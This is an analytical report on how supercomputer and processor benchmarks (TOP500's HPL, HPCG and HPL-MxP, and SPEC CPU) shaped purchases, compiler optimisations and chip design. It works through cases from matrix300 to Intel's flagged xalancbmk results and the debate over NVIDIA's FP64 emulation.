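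Machines score higher on HPL-MxP if they are fast at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. CHIE-4 runs 24.4 times as fast on it as on HPL, and LineShine only 3.6 times as fast. LineShine is therefore sixteen times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, a difference that a buyer who read only the HPL list would miss.

It is harder to establish whether any of these lists changed a purchase. Dongarra and Heroux hoped HPCG would steer designers, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did, because a laboratory that wanted fast memory for its own programs would buy a machine with a good HPCG score even if its staff had never heard of the test. A tender that awarded bidders points for HPCG would be much better evidence.

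Announcements of new supercomputers still cite HPL. AMD (2026) says Alice Recoque, a European machine planned for France, is expected to deliver more than one exaflop of HPL performance. TOP500 calls JUPITER the first exascale system in Europe because it scored 1.000 exaflops on HPL. If JUPITER had been 5 percent smaller, it would have missed the label but served scientists almost as well. A threshold like this gives buyers a reason to add processors until they reach it, and perhaps to prefer processors that perform well on HPL.

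### Pressure to rank, and a refusal

The evidence that officials felt pressure from the ranking is stronger than the evidence that it determined any machine's design. In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the White House, warned against single-minded performance metrics in supercomputing. Communications of the ACM notes that the council's report came five weeks after China's Tianhe-1A topped the list. CRA's *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness* (2011) quotes David Shaw, who co-chaired the working group, calling the contest "an arms race we don't really find beneficial". Shaw argued that first place was exceptionally expensive and did not guarantee a particularly useful machine. He wanted the money spent on research that might leapfrog existing technology, and worried that buying machines would crowd out that research.

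So informed insiders believed that rankings could distort federal spending, although they did not name a purchase that rankings had changed. Officials also looked beyond HPL when judging foreign machines. After another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, led the list, a meeting report by the US National Security Agency and Department of Energy concluded that China had reached near-peer status in supercomputing. It cited the Chinese-designed chip, advances in system software, and three Chinese teams among the finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell prize.

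Oak Ridge's handling of Titan suggests that rank affected at least how much effort the laboratory put into the benchmark. HPCwire (2013) estimated that further tuning might have raised Titan's score to 19 or 20 petaflops, but China's Tianhe-2 was about to enter the list with a reported 31. Jeff Nichols, the laboratory's head of scientific computing, said that "we decided at this point not to waste any more time". If the laboratory had cared about the score as a measurement, Tianhe-2 would not have affected that decision. Titan was already running by then, however, so the episode provides little evidence about why Oak Ridge had chosen its design.

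The clearest case of a buyer resisting the list is Blue Waters, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NCSA's *the most powerful computer in the world*, written while IBM was still the planned supplier, predicts that Blue Waters will deserve that title, though it may not come first on Linpack, because it will sustain at least one petaflop on a broad range of scientific programs. Cray eventually supplied the machine. Kramer (2013), in *Extreme Scale Computational Atmospheric Science*, reports that it met the goal under well-defined metrics, and NCSA's *Blue Waters history* mentions an application that sustained 2.2 petaflops.

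NCSA never entered Blue Waters in the TOP500. In its slides, NCSA (2012) objected that the HPL run takes too long, that peak speed on dense algebra dominates the result, and that rank has no relationship to the work users can get done. In a separate statement, NCSA said it would not submit "this fall or any other time" and had approval from the National Science Foundation, which funded the machine. It feared that the list would "adversely influence our decisions" as new hardware became harder to program.

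NCSA had an interest in making this argument, since it had a machine to defend and could not be sure of first place. The claim that rank has no relationship to useful work is also too strong, since the HPL and HPCG rankings agree closely today. But the purchase is strong evidence that the list did not determine what everyone bought. A major funder paid for a machine whose performance target was based on applications, and accepted that it would not appear in the ranking.

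### China's return

China also kept at least its largest new machines off the list for a time. LineShine is the first Chinese system to lead the list since TaihuLight in 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James, 2026) presents it as the end of years of absence. The return is partial. Xinhua counts 18 Chinese systems on the November list, against 163 from the United States, and TOP500 notes that no other big Chinese machine appeared. The list can't show whether the builders of unlisted machines cared about HPL.

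US export controls seem to have shaped LineShine's design more than any benchmark did. 翁 reports that the controls kept the Shenzhen centre from using American GPUs, and it built the machine entirely from Chinese 304-core processors. LineShine leads on both HPL and HPCG.

The timetable is more suggestive. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) describes early reports that LineShine grew to about 47,000 processors between April and mid-June. The list came out on 23 June. LineShine's official core count works out to 45,360 processors, so the submitted run used nearly all of them. The builders may have timed the expansion to produce a record, or may just have been finishing the machine.

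### AI demand and 64-bit arithmetic

For about a decade, the GPUs in supercomputers got faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL measures. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* calculates that the peak 64-bit (FP64) speed of the general-purpose (vector) units in NVIDIA's GPUs rose 8.3-fold between 2012 and 2020, and another 3.5-fold with the H100, to 33.5 teraflops. The H100's matrix units could do twice that, about 67 teraflops.

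NVIDIA's native FP64 speed on matrix work has since halved in two generations. Its new Rubin GPU offers about 33 teraflops of native FP64, slightly less than the H100's vector units alone. According to TechBriefly (2026), Rubin can reach 200 teraflops on matrix multiplication with emulation, 4.4 times what the previous generation, Blackwell, can do in hardware, which puts Blackwell at about 45. The Next Platform concluded that NVIDIA designs AI chips that can do some scientific computing, while AMD does the reverse.

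AMD projects more than 200 teraflops of native FP64 for its forthcoming MI430X, over six times Rubin's figure. At 80 percent of peak and without emulation, an exaflop on HPL would take about 38,000 Rubin GPUs or about 6,250 MI430Xs. The MI430X will go into Alice Recoque and into Discovery, Oak Ridge's next flagship, which AMD expects in 2028.

Other laboratories have chosen Rubin anyway. NVIDIA (2026) lists the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory among its customers. NVIDIA also uses the list's prestige in its marketing, advertising "TOP500 supercomputing in a single rack" on the basis of 5 petaflops of native FP64. A system needed 2.66 petaflops on HPL to make the June list, so the slogan is plausible. The same rack offers 7 exaflops for AI at lower precision, 1,400 times its FP64 figure.

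AMD objects that emulation works best on problems like HPL. Nicholas Malaya, an AMD researcher quoted by TechBriefly, says it does well on well-conditioned systems, in which a small error in the input causes only a small error in the answer. Many simulations involve systems that are less well-conditioned. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1, but changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 moves it to x = 0, y = 2. Malaya says emulation starts to break down on such problems, which occur in materials science and combustion, and that the errors can grow until a simulation fails. He adds that NVIDIA's method does not fully follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic, needs about twice the memory for the matrices, and offers little to the 60 to 70 percent of scientific workloads that rely on vector operations.

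Dan Ernst of NVIDIA replies that the company's studies found emulated results at least as accurate as those from its matrix hardware. He concedes that emulation doesn't fully handle special values such as negative zero, but says that most users don't need them and that NVIDIA has added checks for the more important ones, such as infinities. The extra memory applies to a single operation, typically on matrices of a few gigabytes, not to the whole program. Ernst also argues that memory speed often limits vector work, so more FP64 units would sit idle. Slides by Bayraktar (2025) describe safeguards that return a calculation to the native hardware when emulation might give a wrong result.

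NVIDIA reports that Quantum Espresso, a program for simulating materials, ran 1.5 times as fast from start to finish with emulation, and that its outputs agreed to 12 significant digits. That answers part of Malaya's point about materials science, but it is one program, and the test used a server graphics card instead of the GPUs that NVIDIA sells for supercomputers. The fallback to native hardware protects accuracy but not speed, so a hard problem could run at Rubin's 33 teraflops. Malaya proposes that the whole field choose a set of applications, which would then be run with and without emulation to check that the answers match. That test would not depend on examples chosen by AMD or NVIDIA, which both have chips to sell.

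NVIDIA would probably not have let its chips' native FP64 performance fall if the TOP500 list had largely determined their design, unless it expected emulated scores to count. HPL may still have had a weaker influence. It may have encouraged more FP64 while scientific laboratories were among the most important buyers of large GPUs, and mattered less once AI companies began to buy far more.

### The November 2026 list

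Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest in its history, and the top ten did not change. The combined HPL score of all 500 machines rose 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflops, after rising 25 percent in the previous six months. LineShine provided more than half of that earlier increase.

Many observers blame AI. 翁, quoting Network World, reports that the list's organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories". *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) also connects the record to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. In August, *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) had already described running HPL as a distraction for the owners of private clusters.

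The scale of AI computing makes this plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100s, as 翁 reports. That many H100s would have a peak FP64 speed of about 1,000 exaflops, fifty times the combined score of the TOP500. The true figure is lower because newer AI chips have relatively less FP64 and HPL never reaches the full peak, but even a tenth of the 1,000 exaflops would be five times the list's combined score.

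Other causes could produce the same record. Laboratories may be keeping machines longer, waiting for the next generation of chips, or being outbid by AI companies. The decline may also have begun earlier, since The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) had already described the November 2025 list as the weakest for new machines since mid-2024. Or more owners may be declining to take part, as NCSA said many government and industry sites were doing when it withdrew Blue Waters, and the TOP500 doesn't show whether a missing machine was never built or just never submitted.

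## How did vendors raise SPEC scores one program at a time?

Unlike HPL, which times a single calculation, SPEC's processor benchmarks time a set of real programs and combine the results. Vendors found that they could still raise the combined score a lot by speeding up just one program. They usually did this by changing the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

### How SPEC builds the score

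SPEC (2026) describes CPU 2026, the current version of its processor benchmark suite, as 52 benchmarks derived from real applications, including a compiler and a Python interpreter. Testers receive the source code and compile it themselves, so a better compiler raises the score on unchanged hardware. The hardware site ServeTheHome calls SPEC CPU as much a benchmark of compilers as of hardware.

SPEC gives each program a ratio by dividing its time on a reference machine by its time on the machine under test. The first reference machine was the VAX 11/780, and the current one is a Lenovo server with a 2018 Ampere chip. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) gives an example using the chess engine Stockfish. The reference time is 1,260 seconds and the tested machine took 196, for a ratio of 6.4. When the tester let the compiler use every instruction the processor supports,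 the time fell to 105 seconds and the ratio rose to 12.

The composite score is the geometric mean of the ratios. For ten programs, this is the tenth root of the product of the ten ratios (Case, *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, 1992). One advantage is that the choice of reference machine cancels out when a buyer divides one machine's score by another's.

If one program in SPEC's ten-program 1989 suite became five times faster and the others didn't change, the composite score would rise by 17 percent, because the tenth root of 5 is about 1.17. In December 1991 SPEC began to score the suite's four integer programs and six floating-point programs separately, as SPECint and SPECfp, which gave each program more weight. The same speedup in one floating-point program would raise SPECfp by 31 percent. The 1992 suites had six integer programs and fourteen floating-point ones, so speeding up one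 program by that much would raise the integer score by 31 percent or the floating-point score by 12 percent.

If one of ten equal ratios rises fivefold, their geometric mean rises by less than their ordinary average, which rises by 40 percent. But a fivefold gain raises the geometric mean by the same proportion on any program, however hard the gain was to achieve and however little time it saved. A compiler team that wants a higher score therefore has good reason to look for the program that is easiest to speed up.

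### matrix300

The 1989 suite included matrix300, a program that only multiplied matrices and spent 99 percent of its time in one line of code, according to the teaching text *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*. SPEC had included it to exercise the memory system. A 300-by-300 matrix takes up 720 kilobytes at 8 bytes per number, whereas a cache of 128 kilobytes seemed huge when the suite came out, as Mashey (1995), one of SPEC's founders, recalls in *gcc as benchmark?*.

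A straightforward program multiplies two matrices by calculating the product one column at a time. For each of the 300 columns, the processor reads the whole of one input matrix, which is too big for the cache and has to be fetched from main memory again. Cache blocking divides the matrices into tiles, say 60 by 60. Two input tiles and one output tile take up 86 kilobytes, so they fit in the cache. The processor finishes all the work on those tiles before it fetches more, and reads each input number from memory about 5 times instead of 300. It does the same arithmetic but spends much less time waiting for data.

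KAP, the preprocessor from Kuck & Associates that Barber defended, made this change to Fortran programs automatically. Case says it made matrix300 five or more times faster. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* compares two compilers on an IBM Powerstation 550. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster, or 730 times as fast as on the VAX. It also sped up nasa7, another program built around small numerical loops, but had essentially no effect on the other eight. The nine programs other than matrix300 ran about 30 to 140 times as fast as on the VAX, so a buyer who expected a figure near 730 would have been disappointed.

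SPEC dropped matrix300 from the 1992 suite partly because, according to Case, it ran in under six seconds on some machines and its input consisted of constants in the source code, which let an aggressive compiler compute much of the answer before the program ran. SPEC moved the input data for all the programs to files on disk.

The new suite gives a rough measure of how much the old scores had been inflated. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40 percent lower on SPECfp92 than on SPECfp89, while Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored only 17 percent lower. Part of both drops may have come from the change of programs, since nine of the fourteen were new. If that change alone lowered every machine's score by 17 percent, IBM's score fell a further 28 percent.

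Matrix300 probably explains much of the 40 percent drop, but not all of it. To cause the whole drop, its ratio would have had to be about 21 times the average of the other five floating-point programs. On the Powerstation 550, its ratio was between 5 and 24 times as high as the others, depending on the program. The gain on nasa7 probably contributed too.

### eqntott

Eqntott, which stayed in the suite in 1992, converts Boolean equations into truth tables. Most of its work is sorting rows of numbers, which requires repeatedly comparing pairs of rows. Weicker, who had written Dhrystone and by then represented Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC, reported measurements in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (1995) showing that the short routine that compares two rows took 79 to 85 percent of the running time.

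The routine works from left to right. At each position it loads one 16-bit number from each row, replaces any 2 with 0, and compares the results. It stops at the first difference and returns −1 if the first row's number is smaller or 1 if it is larger. For example, the rows 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0 match in the first three positions because the 2 counts as 0. In the fourth position 1 is greater than 0, so the routine returns 1.

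Each position requires two loads from memory and several conditional jumps. Jumps are slow because a processor works on several instructions at once and may have to discard some of them when it jumps. To speed up the loop, compiler writers repeated its body several times, which gave the compiler longer stretches of code to rearrange. Some compilers inserted a test that moved straight to the next position if the two original numbers were equal, skipping the checks for 2. Others loaded 32 or 64 bits at a time, fetching two or four numbers with a single instruction.

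Mashey estimates that tuning these few lines raised overall SPECint92 scores by 20 percent. The overall score is the geometric mean of six programs, so eqntott itself must have become about three times faster (1.2 to the sixth power is 2.99). If nothing outside the comparison routine changed, the routine must have become roughly five to six times faster.

SPEC's rules already banned software designed specifically for its benchmarks, but Weicker did not think an outsider could identify such software from the scores. An unusually high ratio for eqntott, or machine code that looked as if someone had written it by hand, might still result from a legal and useful optimisation. He proposed two criteria instead:

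1. The optimisation must produce correct code for every other program as well as for the benchmark.
2. Programs that are similar to the benchmark, but not identical, must benefit in a similar way.

Checking the second requires writing a program nearly identical to the benchmark, compiling it, and comparing its machine code with the benchmark's. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone had recently published several such programs for eqntott. Weicker admitted that this kind of testing was "still more of an art". SPEC's members disagreed about whether SPEC should rule on individual optimisations.

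Within weeks, Intel's compiler turned out to fail the first criterion. Cliff Click, a compiler engineer posting from Motorola, explained in a discussion with Mashey that the compiler's version of the loop could stop too early. Eqntott still gave the right answer on SPEC's input data, so neither SPEC's output check nor Intel's testing caught the error. Mashey noted that people called it a 10 percent bug, because Intel could replace the faulty code with correct code that was somewhat slower.

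SPEC left eqntott out of its 1995 suite. Weicker writes that SPEC might otherwise have withdrawn the program. He adds that programs with such a small "hot spot" are unsuitable as benchmarks, even though real software also has small hot spots.

### art and swim

The 2000 suite had fourteen floating-point programs, so a single gain should have mattered less. One program, art, trains a neural network to find a helicopter and an airplane in a thermal image (SPEC, *179.art*). In November 2001 Sun tested a Blade 1000 workstation with an early version of its new compiler. In the base run, for which Sun had to use common compiler settings, art scored 8,176 on a scale where 100 is the speed of the reference machine. No other program scored above 1,463 (SPEC, *CFP2000 Result*, 2001).

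The trick changes how the program arranges its data. In *reorder class data members to minimize space waste*, pinskia (2007), a developer of the open-source compiler GCC, describes the "art hack" as turning an array of structures into a structure of arrays. Suppose a program keeps a 64-byte record of eight numbers for each neuron, and a loop needs only the first number from each record. Memory delivers data in chunks of perhaps 64 bytes, so the loop has no use for seven eighths of what arrives. If the compiler instead stores all the first numbers together, then all the second numbers, and so on, the loop uses everything it fetches. According to pinskia, Sun's and Intel's compilers could do this, and probably IBM's.

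John McCalpin, a performance specialist at IBM, put the gain on early 900 MHz Sun systems at a factor of 7.1. If the same factor applies to the Blade 1000, art would have scored about 1,150 without the trick, near the top of the range instead of far outside it. The composite would have been about 547 instead of 629, so the trick raised it by 15 percent. But without the trick, art would have taken 226 seconds instead of 32, adding only 3.7 percent to the 5,313 seconds that all fourteen programs took together.

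Sun later sped up a second program, swim. *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark* (McCalpin, 2003) reports that a new compiler option made swim 4.6 times faster on a Sun server. Swim simulates shallow water on a square grid. At every time step it updates each point from its neighbours, which normally requires reading all its arrays from memory.

McCalpin, who had co-written a report on a technique called time-skewing, inferred that Sun was using it. The technique takes one part of the grid through several time steps while its data is still in the cache. Each new value depends on neighbouring points, some of them outside that part, so the program has to work through the grid in a diagonal order across space and time.

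Together, the two tricks raised Sun's throughput score by about 28 percent, the fourteenth root of 7.1 × 4.6. McCalpin accepted that time-skewing gave correct results but expected it to be "very brittle", because a compiler would have to recognise exactly how swim's author had written the calculation, across three subroutines with special handling at the edges. He thought more realistic features, such as an irregular grid, would almost certainly prevent a compiler from applying time-skewing automatically. McCalpin worked for a competitor and had not seen inside Sun's compiler, but anyone could test his objection by rewriting swim slightly and timing it again.

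### libquantum

Libquantum, in the 2006 suite, produced the most extreme ratios. It simulates a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which factorises numbers, according to SPEC's *462.libquantum*. In an early result from SPEC (2006), its ratio was 17.6, and the other eleven programs' ratios ranged from about 8 to 20.

By late 2017, libquantum's ratio had reached 7,860 in a published result for Intel's Xeon Gold 6146, a server processor. The other eleven programs had ratios between 32 and 110. *Apple A12 SPEC CPU2006 results* (Ertl, 2018) compares these figures with the hardware site AnandTech's own test of a similar Xeon, in which libquantum scored 102. Replacing 7,860 with 102 would lower the composite from about 84 to 59, so the higher figure raised the score by 44 percent.

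Rearranging data explains only part of that gap. The Xeon Gold 6146 has twelve cores, and Ertl also lists a published result for a four-core Xeon. The two processors had similar ratios on eleven of the programs, but on libquantum the four-core chip scored only 2,400. Most likely, Intel's compiler had also split libquantum's work across the cores. SPEC had long allowed compilers to do this as long as the source was unchanged. Mashey had complained in 1996 that the practice made scores hard to interpret, because a buyer could not tell one fast processor from two slow ones.

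For *Heroic LLVM optimizations* (2017), Renau, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compiled the suite with GCC for an Intel 6700K and compared his results with Intel's published ones for the same type of chip. Intel's libquantum ratio was 535, about 23 times his 23.1. He attributed Intel's lead across the suite mostly to restructured loops and to changes in data layout, like those for the art benchmark. One way to restructure loops is to merge several passes over a long list into one, so that the processor reads the list from memory only once.

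Intel's overall score was 64 percent higher than Renau's. Libquantum alone would have raised it by 30 percent, so the other programs account for a gain of about 26 percent. Some of that came from a threefold gain on hmmer, but seven of the remaining programs gained between 8 and 55 percent, and GCC beat Intel's compiler on two. So Intel's compiler was probably better in general, but by much less than 64 percent.

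Renau had posted the comparison because he was consulting for Huawei. Its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, wanted to hire a developer to match Intel's compiler on the 2006 suite, or at least get closer. About half of the work would go into LLVM, an open-source compiler, so other users might benefit. But the advertisement shows that Intel's gain on a few benchmark programs could determine what HiSilicon hired people to do. GCC's developers had included something like the art hack in their compiler but did not switch it on at any optimisation level, as Steven Bosscher pointed out in a 2009 exchange.

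### xalancbmk

The most recent dispute involves xalancbmk, a program in the 2017 suite that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. In February 2024 SPEC added a note to published results, nearly all of them for Intel processors. It had ruled that Intel's compiler improved the program's performance by "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a transformation with few other uses. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first reported the notes. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number of affected results at more than 2,600, mostly for Sapphire Rapids processors.

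"Invalidates" is a little strong. SPEC said it would stop publishing results that used the optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could add 9 percent to the integer speed score, which times one copy of each program, and about 4 percent to the rate score, which runs many copies at once. Xalancbmk is one of ten programs in each score, so it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise the composite by 9 percent, since 1.09 to the tenth power is 2.37. For a 4 percent rise, it would have to run about 1.5 times as fast.

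A reader could not have spotted a gain of this size in the published ratios. In one of the marked results (SPEC, 2023), xalancbmk has a ratio of 449, but three other programs have higher ratios, up to 580. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the effect by comparing two servers, each with two 60-core Xeons. The newer server's processors had almost the same cores and higher clock speeds, but its later result used a version of the compiler without the optimisation. It was faster on nine of the ten programs and clearly slower on xalancbmk.

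ServeTheHome also noticed that SPEC added the notes only after Intel had removed the optimisation, and suspected that the parties had settled the matter some time earlier. In the reply TechRadar quotes, Intel said it respected SPEC's decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance", but did not say what the optimisation did or argue that other programs benefited. SPEC's note does not describe the mechanism either, so outsiders cannot easily apply Weicker's second criterion.

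### Which gains were legitimate?

The table compares the six cases. The gains for eqntott and xalancbmk are calculated from the effect on the composite score, while the effects for the other cases are calculated from the reported gains.

| Program | Score | Programs in the mean | Gain on the program | Effect on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matrix300 | SPECmark89 | 10 | over 9 times | 25% |
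| eqntott | SPECint92 | 6 | about 3 times | 20% |
| art | SPECfp2000 | 14 | 7.1 times | 15% |
| swim | SPECfp_rate2000 | 14 | 4.6 times | 12% |
| libquantum | SPECint2006 | 12 | 23 times | 30% |
| xalancbmk | SPECint2017 (speed) | 10 | about 2.4 times | 9% |

The size of a gain is a poor guide to whether it was legitimate. SPEC ruled against the smallest gain in the table, while Barber, Case and Mashey all defended blocking, which produced the second largest. Case called blocking an important improvement in compiler technology and blamed the suite for giving matrix300 too much weight. Blocking did speed up programs that multiply large matrices, but most programs spend less than a tenth of their time doing that, so the composite score overstated the gain for a typical buyer.

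Mashey arranged such practices on a scale from sensible to dishonest. Near the sensible end, compiler writers use benchmarks to find weaknesses in their compilers and fix them for everyone. *New GCC releases comparison and comparison of GCC4.4 and LLVM2.5 on SPEC2000* (Bonzini, 2009) gives examples from GCC, including faster division by powers of two, which SPEC programs had inspired but which could help much other code. Further along the scale, optimisations work correctly but rarely help anything except the benchmark. SPEC now calls these "benchmark specials", and Mashey put the eqntott tricks in this group.

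Some compilers went further and recognised the benchmark itself. Mashey recalled a Fortran compiler that searched the source code for the name "DONGARRA" and, if it found it, assumed the program was Linpack and produced perfect code for it, which did nothing for people running other programs. The most extreme optimisations on his scale would give wrong results in other programs. Intel's optimisation for eqntott was one of these.

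Click disagreed with Mashey about how to classify eqntott, arguing that loading several small numbers at once is a form of vectorisation and the right way to run a filter over a large image. Mashey replied that he had no objection to a compiler that did this for programs in general, as KAP had done with blocking, but complained that vendors seemed to have built very precise recognisers for eqntott. Click agreed that this was distasteful, and explained that the general version was hard to write and, unlike blocking, was not central to any important benchmark.

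Weicker's second criterion is therefore a matter of degree. A programmer could write swim's calculation in many ways, and McCalpin asked how many of them a compiler must handle before its optimisation counts as general. Neither he nor Weicker proposed a number. An optimisation that speeds up only the exact benchmark clearly fails, and one that speeds up most variants clearly passes, but time-skewing may well fall in between.

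Vendors also had a reasonable complaint about SPEC. *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?* (McCalpin, 2001) reports that the 2000 version of swim runs a diagnostic loop at every time step, while the 1995 version ran it about once every 800 steps. SPEC had also added a line that stopped many compilers from reordering the loop, and most of the affected machines ran the program at half speed or less. McCalpin said that if a customer had sent him the program, he would have corrected it and sent it back. SPEC's rules did not let him edit its source code, so he had to persuade IBM's compiler team to add an analysis for such loops, which took far more work. An optimisation that looks absurdly specific may therefore be a workaround for a mistake in the benchmark.

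Even a general optimisation helps only people whose software has been compiled with the new compiler. In 2001 Sun advertised a new processor as up to 72 percent faster on benchmark tests than its predecessor, though the clock speed was only slightly higher. Nathan Brookwood, an analyst quoted in eWeek's *Suns 1GHz SPARC to Pack Punch* (2001), understood that much of the gain came from the compiler. He expected the compiler to help owners of the older chips too, but noted that most people do not recompile their applications when they buy a new processor. Mashey had raised a similar doubt in 1996. Vendors almost always used Intel's reference compilers to produce SPEC scores for Intel machines, and he asked how many developers used those compilers for the software they sold.

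## Did SPEC steer processor design and computer architecture research?

A compiler team can raise a processor's SPEC score after the chip is finished, but its designers make most of their choices years earlier. SPEC could have influenced those choices directly, through the targets companies set for new chips. It could also have influenced them more slowly, through university research, where architects test ideas that manufacturers may later adopt.

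### Planning a chip around an estimate

SPEC's rules for CPU 2026 let companies publish estimated scores because companies use these estimates directly in processor design. A company sets an estimate when it begins a new design, tracks it through successive models of the chip, and checks it against prototypes and then production hardware. SPEC calls these estimates "central to corporate roadmaps", which may compare several generations of processors or different companies' plans.

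Engineers can estimate the score of a chip that doesn't exist yet by recording the instructions a program executes and feeding the recording, called a trace, into a software model that counts the clock cycles the chip would need. They can then change one feature, such as the size of a cache, and run the trace again. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2018* (2018), Samsung ran traces through its models to evaluate design choices and fine-tune its Exynos phone processors. Samsung eventually used 4,026 traces, taken from SPEC's 2000 and 2006 suites, web-browser benchmarks and other sources, so SPEC was one of several influences on the design of these chips.

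The most direct accusation came in 1993, when Gee, Hill and colleagues wrote in *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite* that some developers were choosing design parameters to maximise SPEC performance, possibly at the expense of more realistic work. They were well placed to hear of such things, since Gee had moved to the workstation maker Sun and his co-authors were computer scientists at Wisconsin and Berkeley. But they made the remark only as an aside in a paper about caches, named no company or chip, and offered no evidence for it.

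A benchmark can distort a design even when nobody is trying to game it. Mashey, who worked at the chip designer MIPS and later at Silicon Graphics, pointed out in 1995 that once a benchmark program fits in a cache, doubling the cache hardly speeds it up, although larger programs might gain a lot. If all the test programs already fit in the smaller cache, an architect with room for either a larger cache or another arithmetic unit will think the arithmetic unit looks like the better choice.

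People who contribute programs to SPEC hope to benefit from this influence. Vaughn Betz works on VPR, a tool that lays out circuits on programmable chips. In a testimonial published by SPEC, he says including such tools in the suite will help "drive future CPU improvements" that speed them up. Madhav, Lee and colleagues, who developed the new suite, say in *SPEC CPU* (2026) that its larger size steers designers away from narrow tuning. Both statements come from people with a stake in the suite, and neither identifies a design that SPEC changed.

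Manufacturers also devote chip area to features that raise SPEC scores only slightly. In *SPEC CPU2026*, Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report that, on nine server processors, vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, make up 26.5 percent of the instructions in the AI suite MLPerf but only 1.8 percent in the floating-point programs of CPU 2026. If SPEC scores had been the only goal, designers would have had less reason to build large vector units. However, the 1.8 percent may understate how much these units raise SPEC scores, because Li and colleagues used fairly basic compiler settings.

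### SPEC in architecture research

SPEC built its suites for manufacturers, but researchers soon adopted them. At the 1995 International Symposium on Computer Architecture, a leading conference in the field, 16 papers used SPEC, according to *A Retrospective Look at SPEC Benchmarking* (Henning, 2022).

Many researchers ran only some of SPEC's programs. Citron (2003), in *MisSPECulation*, surveyed 173 papers from three leading conferences and found that 115 used SPEC's integer programs, but only 23 of those used a whole suite. *The Use and Abuse of SPEC* (Hennessy, Citron and colleagues, 2003) records a panel discussion at which he presented updated figures covering 209 papers, 66 percent of which used SPEC. Papers that used the 2000 integer suite ran an average of eight of its twelve programs. Thirty papers explained why they had left programs out, and more than 80 gave no reason.

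Leaving out programs can change a result considerably. Suppose a new cache design makes eight of the twelve programs 10 percent faster, and the researchers report only those eight. If the design does nothing for the other four, the gain on the whole suite is 6.6 percent. If it makes them 10 percent slower, the gain is only 2.9 percent. Citron told the panel that the fewer programs researchers used, the higher their speedups were.

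The panel disagreed about why researchers left programs out of their results. David Patterson of Berkeley noted that the conference had rejected about 80 percent of submissions, and that some people had told him their results "don't look too good" with every program included. Gurindar Sohi of Wisconsin thought that 95 percent of researchers were honest and that most omissions had innocent causes. For example, experimental compilers often can't handle every program, and floating-point programs are of little use for testing a new way to predict branches.

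Citron's own data give Sohi some support. The nine programs that researchers used most were the nine that had a set of smaller inputs, called MinneSPEC, so researchers seem to have been looking more for short simulations than for flattering results. Running the twenty SPEC92 programs through simulated caches took Gee and colleagues three to four years of machine time, spread over seven machines. In *Wait of a Decade*, Panda, Song and colleagues expected that simulating all of CPU 2017 would become extremely difficult, but warned that a random selection of its programs could mislead.

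Choosing a subset more carefully may help, although Heiser insists in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes* that no subset of SPEC is representative. Li and colleagues grouped the CPU 2026 programs by how they behaved on real processors. They report that in each of the four suites, four or five of the 12 to 14 programs preserve at least 96.4 percent of the suite's behaviour. Such a subset is useful for comparing existing machines but less reliable for testing a new idea, because two programs that behave alike on today's caches may respond differently to a new kind of cache.

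Selective reporting inflates results, but it isn't evidence that SPEC changed what researchers studied. Most of the papers in Citron's survey were about memory or the data path, the part of the processor that carries out instructions, and these papers relied heavily on SPEC. The suite may have drawn researchers to problems it could measure, or people already working on those problems may have chosen it as the obvious test. Patterson observed that researchers now counted low double-digit improvements as successes, though they would once have considered them negative results, and suggested that it might be time to work on other problems. Sohi wanted the field to rely less on SPEC for new ideas and to write small tests of its own. Both suspected that the field had become too attached to the suite, but neither named a line of research that it had displaced.

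### Instruction caches and data centres

SPEC's influence does harm mainly where its programs behave differently from the software that processors usually run. One important difference is in how programs fetch instructions. A processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast cache. If the next instruction isn't there, the processor may have to wait for it to come from a slower cache or main memory. A numerical program that repeats a short loop rarely has this problem, but a web service that runs a lot of code for each request can have it constantly.

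Gee and colleagues found that SPEC92 barely tested this part of a processor. Eleven of its twenty programs generally missed the instruction cache less than once in 10,000 fetches, even when the cache held only a few kilobytes. None made significant use of more than 128 kilobytes. Average miss rates were as low as a quarter of the "design targets", typical rates that co-author Smith had derived from hardware measurements and simulations of many kinds of work.

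Gee and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the way SPEC runs its programs. Each program has the machine almost to itself, and the operating system accounted for only 1.5 percent of the running time. On a shared machine, tasks keep displacing one another's instructions from the cache, and operating-system code tends to loop less than ordinary programs. They concluded that SPEC92 represented Unix workstations running a single compute-bound job. People did use workstations this way, and workstations were SPEC's main market at the time. The design targets also covered large shared computers, so some gap was expected. But the scores were a problem for anyone who used them to design or buy a server.

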